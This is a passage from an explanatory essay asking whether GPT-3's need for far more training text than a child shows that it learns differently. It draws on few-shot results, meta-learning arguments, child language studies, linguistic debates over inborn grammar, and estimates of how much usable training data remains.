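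Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that the two learners had the same kind of input. How much this difference explains GPT-3's need for more words depends on the ability in question and is mostly unmeasured. Relying on the raw ratio assumes that a child's other advantages are worth almost nothing, while dismissing it because children can see assumes that those advantages are worth hundreds of billions of words. There is little evidence for either assumption.

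## Learning from nothing and learning a new task afterwards

The data gap measures how efficiently GPT-3 learned from scratch, but people used it after pretraining, when a few examples were often enough to get it to do something new. Its admirers counted only those examples. In the arguments of 2020 and 2021, people could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether GPT-3 learned efficiently.

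Suppose a learner takes in P words before it meets a task, and then n words of instructions and examples for the task itself. Efficiency from scratch depends on P + n, and efficiency on a new task depends on n alone. For GPT-3, P is about 225 billion. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, so n was at most about 1,500. If the same learner goes on to do k different tasks, the average cost of each is

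P/k + n.

GPT-3's pretraining is an absurd amount of text for learning a single task. Divided among a million tasks, it comes to 225,000 words each, about as much as a long novel. Nobody knows how many really different tasks GPT-3 could do, so this calculation can't give the true amount of data per task. The same division applies to people, because their early experience also helps with every task they take up later.

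### What GPT-3 picked up from its prompts

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in its context window. They thought one example or none was the fairest comparison with people, who are often given tasks that way.

| Test | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
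| Questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Analogies from the American college entrance test (% correct) | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The average college applicant got 57% on the analogies, and guessing would give 20%. GPT-3's 71.2% on trivia was the best result for any model answering from memory, including models fine-tuned for the task. The examples in its prompt were different questions from the ones it was tested on, so they could show it little more than the format. It scored 64.3% without them, so nearly all of the 71.2% came from pretraining.

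Examples mattered far more in five word-unscrambling puzzles that the researchers invented. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word such as "succession" after a random symbol or space was inserted between each pair of letters. With 100 examples in the prompt, it solved 66.9% of these, 38.6% of the puzzles that rotated a word's letters, 40.2% of an easier kind of anagram and 15.1% of a harder kind. No model could recover a word spelled backwards. With one example, GPT-3's scores fell by half or more, and with only an instruction it could rarely solve any of the puzzles. Brown and colleagues concluded that it did seem to learn the puzzles from the prompt, since such artificial puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text, but they couldn't be certain.

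"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also plots accuracy on the inserted-symbol puzzle against the number of examples, and larger models improved more with each extra example. Averaged over 42 tests, scores rose steadily with model size when the models were given no examples, and faster when they were given many, although the researchers warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

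These models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the steeper curves are evidence that a bigger network learns faster from its prompt, but not that it needed such a large corpus to do so.

The blogger nostalgebraist criticized the paper when it came out, in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". It would be important if GPT-3 could learn as it went along in a data-efficient, humanlike way, but the paper had dozens of graphs of performance against model size and only two against the number of examples. On SuperGLUE, one example helped and further examples added little. The arithmetic tests seemed even less informative, because the prompts contained 50 solved sums. Somebody who can add doesn't need 50 examples to see that the task is addition, and it is hard to say what the fiftieth adds to the first 49. On this reading, a model learns how to do a task in pretraining and uses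 the examples only to identify which task to do.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task entirely from scratch or recognises one that was in its training text. They described a range between the two, and thought GPT-3's place in it probably varied by task. It must have learned to translate during pretraining, while the word puzzles and made-up words were the most likely cases of learning something new. They added that nobody is sure how much people learn from scratch either.

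### One definition, one new word

Psychologists who study children's language test whether a child can use a new word after hearing it explained once. Brown and colleagues tried this with GPT-3. A person wrote the first part of the prompt, which gave a made-up word, "whatpu", its definition (a small, furry animal native to Tanzania) and a sentence using it. The prompt then gave the definition of another made-up word, and GPT-3 had to write a sentence using that word. After reading that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about playing tag with a little sister who "got really excited and she started doing these crazy farduddles". It used the plural of "farduddle" after seeing only the singular.

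GPT-3 produced five such sentences, and the researchers judged all five correct or at least plausible. The weakest used "screeg", which was defined as swinging a sword at something: "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The researchers ran the test in one sitting and didn't discard or repeat any attempts.

nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than almost anything else in the paper and couldn't understand why it had received so little attention, when around 40 other tasks had proper scores. Five successes are too few to establish much. A model that succeeded only 55% of the time would still get five in a row about once in twenty attempts. The test was also easier than what children usually face, since the definition gave the meaning in words GPT-3 already knew. It shows that GPT-3 could fit a word with a known meaning into a sentence. Working out a meaning from one use of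 the word is a different task, and Brown and colleagues did not test it.

### Gwern Branwen's explanation

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued that these results were the most important thing about GPT-3. He thought that training a simple network on enough varied text turns a slow learner into one that learns new tasks quickly, even though nobody designed it to. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. His explanation goes roughly like this:

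1. A very large network contains a huge number of possible smaller models, each a different way of predicting the text.
2. Early in training, the ones that memorise examples or rely on superficial patterns do best, because they are the easiest to learn.
3. GPT-3's text contains so many sums that memorising them all would take up far too much of the network. A model that has worked out how to add eventually predicts better and takes less space.
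4. The text also contains a great many kinds of task, in many variations, and learning each separately becomes wasteful in the same way. What predicts best is a general method of working out from the text so far what is going on and continuing it.

That method has to work without changing the network's weights. Branwen suggests that it relies on attention, the part of a transformer that calculates, at each token, how much to draw on each earlier token. The results of these calculations vary with the prompt, and he describes them as "fast weights", temporary settings that adapt the network to the current task while the permanent weights stay fixed. Long and varied training has shaped the permanent weights to produce useful temporary ones.

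He supports this with results from other kinds of AI. Programs that trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs that trained on thousands of levels began to handle levels they had never seen. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, had said that meta-learning simply happens when a system with memory trains on a series of related tasks.

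If Branwen is right, P and n are connected, because the enormous corpus makes a handful of examples sufficient. Training is expensive, but developers do it once and can then reuse the model on new tasks for almost nothing. However, he called the reason large networks generalise so well "heavily debated", and nobody had observed the competition between smaller models that he describes. OpenAI's experiments tested only his claim about size. His claim about text gets some support from the BabyLM contest, where models trained on about as many words as a child encounters did not reliably develop in-context learning.

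### Kokotajlo's question

In October 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong how often a name had to appear in GPT-3's training text before the model learned it. He was puzzled that people called neural networks data-hungry even after pretraining, while other research suggested that big networks might soon need to see each item only once.

Kokotajlo asked GPT-3 about people in the community around LessWrong, and it knew many of them. If a name had to appear 10,000 times for GPT-3 to learn it, each of these people would have been mentioned once in every 22 million words of the training text, and the names together would have been implausibly common. Google found about 10,000 pages for many of the names. Since GPT-3 was trained on only a fraction of the web, Kokotajlo guessed that each name had appeared in its training text perhaps 1,000 times, or 100.

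Another participant tested GPT-3 on an Estonian politician with 33,000 search results, and it got his country right but described him as a software developer. The training text may have contained an unusual amount about AI and the people who discuss it online, in which case judging by search results would make GPT-3 look like a faster learner than it was. Someone else cited research in which language models reproduced text that appeared in only one training document, though usually more than once in that document.

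Reciting a string is a weak form of knowledge. One commenter proposed a better test: plant an invented fact in the training text, such as "Ixlthubs live in the water", then check whether the model also assigns a higher probability to the claim that ixlthubs can't survive on land. This would measure how much a learner infers from a fact, as well as whether it remembers it.

The reply that cleared up most of the confusion distinguished total efficiency, in learning from scratch, from marginal efficiency, in learning a new task. GPT-3's total efficiency was low, since it needed more than 1,000 times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime. The distinction is right, but the reply overstated GPT-3's marginal efficiency when it claimed that GPT-3 could learn a new text-based task as easily as a person can. GPT-3 couldn't reverse a word after 100 examples, and it did little better than chance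 at judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense.

Kokotajlo argued that even the total was unfair. He estimated that by the age of 20 a person has read about 300 million tokens, at 500 a minute for ten hours a week, and heard another 150 million. But that person has also seen the equivalent of 20 years of video, which he put at about 10¹⁶ pixels after somebody reminded him that the eye compresses what it sees. If all of that counts as pretraining, it is no longer obvious that people learn more efficiently than GPT-3. He guessed that they still do, and that the human brain's greater size might explain the difference. He said he didn't trust the argument enough to rely on it.

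A commenter objected that he had counted the rest of a person's life as data without counting the rest of their abilities as results. People can hold a conversation while walking around a room and handling objects, but GPT-3 could only hold a limited kind of conversation. A fair comparison would measure text-based abilities against the text learned from, or all abilities against all experience, and in the commenter's view people win both by a wide margin.

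Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained a network the size of a brain on the quantity and variety of data a person gets, so nobody knew how it would perform. A person who had experienced only text would also be hopeless at everything else. The objection he was answering does refute any claim that GPT-3 had matched human efficiency. But his answer still matters, because we can't infer from GPT-3's record what a network would do with a child's experience when no network has had it.

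Experimental evidence suggests that people learn new things quickly largely because of their earlier experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the 2026 LessWrong post that estimated how much data the eyes take in, describes a 2018 study by Dubey and others, who altered a simple platform game so that its ladders, monsters and keys were no longer recognisable. Players took under two minutes on average to finish the normal version, but more than 20 when the researchers hid all the main visual cues about objects. Many resorted to memorising moves. A program that learned by exploring, without prior expectations about objects, barely slowed down when the researchers hid most of the same cues, though they tested it on a smaller game.

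Neither a person's few minutes of practice nor GPT-3's test on five made-up words measures learning from scratch. The post compares a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons to fine-tuning after two decades of pretraining.

### The zebra and the farduddle

A three-year-old who learns "zebra" after someone points one out once can be compared with GPT-3 learning "farduddle" from one sentence. The child's word count below is based on the average for families in the Denver recordings.

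| | Child of three | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the example | About 13 million words, and three years of seeing, touching and talking | About 225 billion words |
| The example | An adult points at a zebra and names it | A one-sentence definition, after a sample answer for another word |
| What the learner has to work out | Whether the word means the animal, its stripes or what it is doing | How to use a word with this meaning in a sentence |
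| Cost from scratch | 13 million words, plus everything else | 225 billion words |
| Cost on the new task | One pointing | One definition and one sample answer |
| Afterwards | Something may remain in memory | The weights are exactly as they were |

Counting from scratch, the child needed about one 17,000th as many words as GPT-3. On the new task they are roughly level, so either comparison alone is incomplete. The child could learn from one pointing because she already knew horses and stripes, and knew that adults tend to name what they point at. One definition was enough for GPT-3 because its training text contained "jump" in an immense number of sentences.

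A child who is taught a new word may forget it by next week and need to hear it again, but the second lesson can build on whatever is left of the first. GPT-3 keeps nothing from a definition once the prompt is deleted, so a thousandth explanation of the made-up word "farduddle" would start from the same place as the first. A user can paste the definition into every new prompt, much as a person can carry a dictionary, but at 15 words each, about 100 definitions would fill the prompt and leave no room for a question.

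### Making it last

To keep a new word or skill, a model has to store it in its weights, which means further training. Its data needs then look much less like a person's. In the 2021 discussion, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI's guidance for fine-tuning GPT-3 recommended at least 500 examples. Another, who had often fine-tuned a smaller model, found that one pass through the new text worked best, and that further passes helped the model copy the text but made it worse at anything else. A single reading can therefore change the weights in a useful way, but a dependable new skill seems to require many different examples.

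In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel accepts for the sake of argument that pretraining might be a way of catching up with evolution. His main complaint about current systems is that they still need so much data for each skill they add later. AI companies hire hundreds of specialists per skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. By contrast, a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, and Patel writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

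Others in the field also treat this weakness as central. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi says a key question is how heavily further progress will depend on continual learning, the ability to keep learning after the main training ends and to retain what is learned. He is less pessimistic than Patel about many of the details.

The small models in the child-language studies are weaker still, because they can't reliably use a new word even while it is in their input. The larger GPT-2 trained on recordings from children's homes did barely better than guessing when it had to infer that a made-up kind of thing has the properties of its category. That fits Branwen's view that a network can learn from a single sentence only after it has learned a great deal else.

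Patel's figures are rough estimates of how much data companies buy to make a skill reliable enough to sell. A model may need much less data to learn the skill clumsily, and a person who has just read one book about a programming language is also clumsy with it.

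## Does needing more data mean learning differently?

Premise 4 of the argument is that a learner that needs far more data than a person generalises differently from a person. This is not always true, because a learner can need more data and still arrive at the same generalisation. It might be true of most learners, but only experiments can settle that.

### Slow learners and fast ones

Take the two rules for English questions again. The word-order rule moves the first "is" to the front, and the structure rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Suppose a learner starts with some odds on each rule and revises them as it hears questions that fit only the structure rule, such as "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the structure rule after n of these questions are

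starting odds × Rⁿ,

where R is how many times more probable such a question is if the structure rule is correct. If R is 10, a learner that starts at 1,000 to 1 against the structure rule reaches even odds after three questions, and 1,000 to 1 in favour after six. A learner that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour needs none. Both finish with the rule that English speakers use, although one needed more data. A learner that gives the structure rule no chance at all will never adopt it, even if it masters every short question in a day.

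Both kinds occur in neural networks. On MSGS, the BabyLM test of whether models prefer grammatical rules to superficial ones, models like RoBERTa needed more than a billion words before they preferred the grammatical ones. That is over twice the 400 million words that a very keen reader might take in by age 20. The preference was slight, with the full RoBERTa scoring only 0.24 out of a possible 1. English questions give a clearer example. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier studies in which models trained on huge internet corpora did well on tests of questions like the one about the barking dog.

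They also trained small networks that learned quickly but picked up the wrong rule. The training data was 10,870 pairs of statements and questions taken from speech to children, such as "you can spell your name" and "can you spell your name?" On ordinary questions held back from training, the networks got the first word right almost every time. But on statements like "a boy who is playing can try", where the word-order rule and the structure rule give different questions, they followed the word-order rule more often.

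Networks with different designs can also learn different rules from identical data. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* describes an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on the same small dataset, which fitted both a structural rule and a word-order rule. Transformers inferred the structural rule. LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what came before, inferred the word-order rule unless the researchers added attention.

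### Networks given a child's amount of speech

GPT-3 differs from a child in so many ways that comparing the two can't show what effect the amount of data has. Training a network on roughly as many words as a child hears and seeing which rules it learns is more informative. Yedetore and colleagues trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs to predict the next word in 8.5 million words of speech to North American children from CHILDES, leaving out the children's own speech. Both kinds of network predicted new speech better than a 5-gram model did, and most of the models did well on most of the grammar tests in Zorro.

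The researchers then wrote statements containing two auxiliary verbs, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", and made six possible questions from each. An English speaker would choose "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often gave the highest probability to the equivalent of "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which moves the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main one. Two of the six questions depend only on sentence structure: the correct one and "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" The LSTMs chose one of these two 26% of the time, and the transformers 27%. Children between three and five also make many mistakes with such questions, but their mistakes usually respect the structure, such as saying "did" twice.

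Yedetore and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a learner needs a built-in preference for structure to get this right from what children hear, though they acknowledge that their results can't rule out another general-purpose learner succeeding. They also tested whether hearing many other kinds of sentence might teach a network that language has structure, by training networks on all of the CHILDES speech before the question pairs. With this extra training, the LSTMs followed the structure rule a little more often, but the transformers followed it less.

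The match with children is imperfect. The average Denver child hears 8.5 million words in about two years, so the three- to five-year-olds in the comparison had probably heard considerably more. The networks also had no access to tone of voice or visual information. Mueller and Linzen's transformers did come to prefer the structure rule after pretraining on simple language. Millière notes that in their experiments the number of layers mattered more for this preference than the number of parameters. The transformers that learned the word-order rule had only four layers, which may explain some of the difference in results, though the training tasks differed too.

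Models do better on other parts of grammar. Millière describes a study by Misra and Mahowald of phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They removed every such phrase from a corpus of 100 million words and trained models on the rest. The models still generalised to new examples, probably by extending patterns from more common phrases. Linguists admire children for generalising beyond their data, and these networks did so with a human-scale amount of text.

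### How a vocabulary grows

The evidence about questions concerns what a network has learned by the end of training. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how word learning proceeds in children and language models. Frank used reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in five datasets, three from American English and one each from Norwegian and Japanese. Each parent went through a standard list at least three times as the child grew, marking the words the child could say.

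Frank starts from a common picture of word learning in which each word is a bucket and each time the child hears the word, a drop falls in. The child knows the word when the bucket is full. His model asks whether the drops get bigger as the child gets older:

log-odds that child i says word j at age t = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(t/18) + log H − δⱼ

Here t is the child's age in months, δⱼ is the difficulty of the word, and H is the constant number of waking hours in a month. ξᵢ measures how efficiently the child learns overall, and κᵢ (kappa) is the acceleration exponent. If κ is 1, the odds that a child says a word rise in proportion to age. They also rise in proportion to the total speech heard, because the amount heard per hour hardly changes over these years. If κ is greater than 1, an older child learns more from the same amount of speech.

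The average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3 in the five datasets. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13% with κ at 1, but 75% with κ at 11.5, the value for one of the English datasets. Frank tried several other versions of the analysis, including different selections of words and children, and κ stayed far above 1 in all of them.

For the comparison with language models, Frank trained GPT-2 networks on between 0.5 million and 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children. He used 18 amounts of text and trained ten networks on each, with different starting points. The largest amount is roughly what a three-year-old from a talkative home has heard. For about 600 words, he tracked how the −log p penalty changed as the amount of text grew. He fitted an S-shaped curve for each word and measured its steepness, which has the same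 units as κ. The steepness values clustered around 1.

This fits the usual learning curve, in which each tenfold increase in text removes the same share of the reducible error that remains. For these networks the share was about 52%. Frank calculated an equivalent share for children and found that it rose as they learned more words.

He suggests that children may get more out of each sentence over these years, both because their memory and processing speed improve and because they learn to learn, for example by using the words they know to guess the meaning of one they don't. He doubts that adults' speech explains the acceleration, because parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and training models on text ordered by difficulty has not helped them much.

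The study has important limits. Parents' reports depend partly on how well a child can pronounce words, which also improves with age. Frank compared how well different models fitted the reports but didn't change any child's experience, so he can't say what causes the acceleration.

The benchmark of 1 also depends on what steady learning is assumed to look like. Suppose a child starts saying a word after hearing it a fixed number of times, with every hearing counting equally. If that number were 40 and the hearings came at random intervals, the change from not saying the word to saying it would be quite sudden, with a steepness of about 11, even without any acceleration. Parents' yes-or-no ticks on a word list may well reflect a threshold like this, whereas a network's probability for a word changes gradually. Fitting the same curve to both, as Frank did in a further check, doesn't remove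 that difference.

But Frank has a separate reason to think children speed up. He estimated how many times a child has heard each word by the age when half of children say it, and the number was much smaller for words learned later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. A fixed threshold explains this only if the words children learn later happen to need fewer hearings.

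None of these networks was trained on more than 24 million words, so the experiment doesn't cover GPT-3. GPT-3 could use the made-up word "farduddle" after one definition, which a small network can't do, and this is a kind of accelerating return. But GPT-3 needed billions of words of training to develop this ability, and it can use the new word only while the definition is in the prompt.

### Which words come first

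Models and children also learn words in a different order. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four networks, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tracked 611 words from the kind of checklist parents fill in to report their children's vocabulary. They counted a word as learned once the network's predictions of it were halfway between random guessing and its best performance. For children, they used the age at which half could say the word.

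| | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in order explained by word frequency alone | 1% | 91% to 94% |
| Words for things one can see or touch | Earlier | No effect |
| Short words | Earlier | Later |
| Nouns | Before verbs and adjectives | After them in GPT-2 and one LSTM, no clear difference in the other two networks |
| Words that tend to occur in long sentences | Later | Later in three of the four networks |
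| Some of the first words | ball, daddy, woof | a, of, the |
| Some of the last words | basement, if, which | giraffe, popsicle, zebra |

The 1% figure understates how much frequency matters to children. Among words of the same type, children tend to learn the more frequent ones earlier, but words like "if", which are very common yet learned late, hide this pattern. Even so, the five factors Chang and Bergen examined together explained only 43% of the variation in when children learn words, compared with more than 90% in the networks. They attribute the difference to what children see, do and share with other people. For example, children say "ball" early because they play with balls.

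Some of the contrast must come from differences in the text. The networks were trained on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia, where the word "popsicle" is rare, while the researchers measured word frequency for children in a CHILDES corpus of 7.5 million tokens. But training on the right kind of speech doesn't remove the difference, since even the small models trained on recordings from children's homes did no better than a plain count of word frequency.

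Millière reports that Evanson and others trained 48 GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles and compared them with 54 children between 18 months and six years old. The models learned simple sentences, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses, in the same order as the children. The models seemed to rely on shortcuts for the hardest structures. The shared order is weak evidence that models and children learn in the same way, because any learner tends to learn easy things before hard ones.

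### Predicting how people read

Researchers can also compare a trained model with adults. People generally spend longer reading a word that is hard to predict, and according to surprisal theory the extra effort is proportional to the word's surprisal, −log p. Pretraining lowers this same quantity. Researchers can therefore check how well a model's surprisal for each word in a passage predicts the time people spend reading that word.

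*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) compared more than two dozen models with different designs and amounts of training text. In general, the models that predicted the next word best also predicted people's reading times best. With larger models, this relationship reversed. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 13 models from two families on two sets of reading times and found that models with more parameters predicted text better but reading times less accurately.

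The amount of training text seems to matter, as well as the size of the network. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts* (2023) found that models matched people's reading most closely after training on about two billion tokens. That is about 1.5 billion words, nearly four times what a very keen reader might take in by age 20 but only a 150th of GPT-3's training text. On this measure, the most humanlike models were trained on an amount of text much closer in scale to a person's reading than to GPT-3's.

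In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), with Linzen as one of the senior authors, argue for training models on a human amount of text, partly because this would help test theories like surprisal. Two more recent papers point in a similar direction. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) makes the recommendation in its title, and *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the models that best predict reading times behave as if they only counted short runs of words.

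However, data may not be the cause of the mismatch between large models and human readers. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) reports that models predict human reading behaviour better when researchers restrict how much of the preceding text they can use. GPT-3 has access to all of the last 2,000 tokens, which a person can't remember exactly. The mismatch may also come from researchers normally taking predictions from the network's last layer, although they can extract them from any layer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports that the inner layers of larger models match both reading behaviour and brain measurements better. If that holds up, large models contain humanlike expectations, and the later layers replace them with more accurate ones.

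These results give premise 4 limited support. A network trained on hundreds of billions of words has learned more than a person has, so it predicts more of what it reads and its expectations differ from a person's. But the results don't show whether it uses different rules for cases it has not seen.

### What the linguists disagree about

This debate is most heated over Noam Chomsky's approach to language. In a 2023 paper, Steven Piantadosi claimed that modern language models refute it. Part of his argument is that learners don't need inborn grammar, because the models learn grammar even though their design is "relatively unconstrained". He accepts that current models need very large networks and a great deal of data to do this, but he expects training on small datasets to improve.

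In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz answer with a result from the mathematical theory of learning that no method can learn every possible pattern from arbitrary examples with a feasible amount of data and computation. So a learner that succeeds on little data must have ruled out most patterns in advance. Piantadosi had cited a 2007 proof by Chater and Vitányi that an ideal learner can learn any computable language from examples. But that learner must make calculations no computer can complete, and the proof covers only certain kinds of examples.

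The best argument for something like premise 4 is that the fewer patterns a learner rules out, the more data it needs, so a child who learns from little must be ruling out a lot. But a learner that needs a lot of data doesn't necessarily rule out few patterns. It may rule out the wrong ones, or its training method may waste information. OPT-125M scored ten points below ELC-BERT on BLiMP after training on the same 100 million words, and nobody would attribute that gap to an inborn grammar in ELC-BERT.

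Kodner, Payne and Heinz also doubt that small models have learned as much as their scores suggest. In two-thirds of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement sentences, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model that matched each verb to the first noun would get them all right without any knowledge of structure. This doesn't account for ELC-BERT's result on MSGS, but it is a good reason not to rely on BLiMP alone.

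The evidence from children's mistakes with the past tense seems stronger. Children learning English sometimes say "feeled" for "felt", applying the regular ending where it doesn't belong, in about 5% to 10% of cases. They almost never make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" for "winged" on the model of "sang" (about 0.2%). Children often get worse for a time when they discover the regular rule. Neural networks have reached high accuracy on past tenses without reproducing this pattern. Their errors depend too much on how common each form is, and they don't show the temporary decline where they should, so they differ from children in how they generalise.

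Kodner, Payne and Heinz think a model's failures are more informative than its successes. A success doesn't prove that the model learned as a child does, just as a good mark doesn't prove that a student understood the material, since the student may have cheated. A failure, however, shows that this model, trained this way, is not a good model of a child. Millière points out that a failure doesn't show that people couldn't learn the same thing from the same data. But if a model succeeds despite lacking a child's advantages, that is good evidence that a child could learn the same thing without them. The two positions are compatible, because one concerns how children learn, which is the subject of Premise 4, and the other concerns what the data make it possible to learn.

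It therefore matters whether a model lacks a child's advantages or has extra ones of its own. Wilcox and colleagues argue that a model can weaken the case for inborn grammar only if it was trained on no more examples of a construction than a child typically hears. A model with thousands of times a child's data may have encountered many sentences that show which of two rules is correct. Wilcox and colleagues add that internet text probably includes linguistics textbooks, which discuss these sentences and identify the correct version. On this view, GPT-3 is the wrong model to use as evidence against Chomsky, however good its grammar is.

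Millière calls the claim that language models refute Chomsky "somewhat premature". He thinks they undermine the strongest nativist claim, that nobody could learn grammar from examples alone, but that the evidence against more modest claims, such as that children need some inborn help to learn as fast as they do, is still tentative. He also notes that ordinary transformers and LSTMs have general biases that aren't specific to language, so moderate supporters and opponents of inborn grammar could end up agreeing. They would still have to decide what to call such biases. When Piantadosi suggests building some principles into networks so that they learn from less data, Kodner, Payne and Heinz reply that this would be a form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's term for inborn grammar. Piantadosi could fairly answer that a bias isn't a grammar if it applies equally to language, music and maps.

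### Premise 4 once the data are matched

Networks trained on about as much speech as a small child hears still tended towards the word-order rule, and their vocabularies grew nothing like children's. The difference between networks and children must therefore come from something other than the quantity of data, such as the network's inductive biases, a child's other sources of information, or the way a child's brain matures.

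Models trained on more data have also tended to learn a more humanlike grammar. Models trained on internet corpora handled questions that networks trained on CHILDES got wrong, and RoBERTa followed grammatical rules only after a billion words. GPT-3's grammar may therefore be more humanlike than if it had trained on only as much language as a child gets, and premise 4 would be a misleading basis for predicting which sentences GPT-3 accepts.

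Premise 4 works better as a claim about the biases a learner starts with. A network that needs a billion words to learn a rule that children follow by age five probably started without whatever makes children favour it. Millière describes an experiment by McCoy and Griffiths that supports this. They trained a network to share the biases of a Bayesian model that learns artificial languages from very few examples. The network then needed few examples too, and after training on speech to children, it did better than ordinary networks on several parts of English grammar. The same change in bias reduced the data the network needed and improved what it learned, so how much data a learner needs and what it learns can have a common cause.

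The evidence supports the conclusion that GPT-3 did not reach its generalisations in a humanlike way, although most of that evidence comes from much smaller networks. The generalisations themselves were humanlike for some constructions and not for others, and we can't tell which from the number of words GPT-3 read.

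## Would general AI have to learn from as little data as a person?

Premise 6 uses how GPT-3 learned to predict when general AI will arrive. Even if GPT-3 learned in an unhumanlike way, the premise needs a reason why a machine must learn as people do before it can do their work. *AI Learning Efficiency* defines intelligence, but its definition doesn't provide that reason. It also describes AGI as the point where models approach human-level reasoning and can replace many workers, and a definition of intelligence can't settle whether models will reach that point.

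### Pinker and Aaronson

Steven Pinker's version of the argument was more careful than premise 6. In a June 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether enlarging such networks is the way to build better AI.

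He used the quantity of training text as evidence only on the scientific question. He wrote that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children "get pretty good after 3 years". His word count is about double the true figure, but this doesn't affect his point. His other evidence included GPT-3's lapses of common sense and the fact that a half-trained GPT produces nothing like baby talk. He thought the two questions were related, because a model that fails at something people do easily may lack a mechanism that people have. Still, a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

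He doubted AGI for a different reason. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so he thought there were as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that "general intelligence" meant nothing. He expected a succession of better gadgets. In this argument he mentioned training data only in passing, when he agreed that enormous training sets at best compensate for a model's lack of a world model, an internal picture of how things work.

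Aaronson didn't dispute the word counts. He admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of a program that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks 1,000 times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If the brain is a kind of computer, simulating Einstein's neurons would in principle produce such a program, so the remaining question is one of engineering. He wrote that nobody knew the answer, but that everyone would know vastly more by the end of the decade.

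A simulated Einstein would learn as efficiently as the original, so the example doesn't show that an inefficient learner could achieve as much. Aaronson did say he expected real AI systems to depart from nature whenever that was convenient, and he cited aeroplanes as a precedent.

Pinker replied that AI wasn't heading towards an artificial Einstein, and that developers would instead train a network on billions of solved physics problems and hope it learned the patterns. He added that science depends on particle accelerators and clinical trials, whose results arrive only as fast as the world allows. He was objecting to the idea of speeding up a genius, but the point also applies to data efficiency, because a learner that needs more results has to wait longer for them.

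### Running out of text

If models need far more text than people do, developers may run out of it before they reach AGI. This worry dates to 2020, when some readers of OpenAI's research on scaling calculated that GPT-3 was already near the point where larger networks would need much more text to keep improving, so data would limit its successors before computing power did. Others replied that the calculation was too vague to locate that point, and that models might grow 100 to 1,000 times larger before reaching it.

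Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to measure the supply. The largest part is the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They estimated it as follows:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number moved the central estimate to 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimates for other sources are rougher.

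| Source | Tokens (trillions) | Multiple of GPT-3's 300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 430 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 1,700 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and private messages | 3,100 | 10,300 |
| Images, converted to an equivalent number of tokens | 300 | 1,000 |
| Video, converted in the same way | 1,350 | 4,500 |

Much of the web is junk, and they judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting performance. But a model can benefit from training on the same text several times, which they counted as having up to five times as much text. After both adjustments, the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens, or 1,000 times GPT-3's training text.

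The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. On that trend, developers would use the whole stock of text in 2028, with an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. It could happen a year or more earlier because many developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal, to make them cheaper to run.

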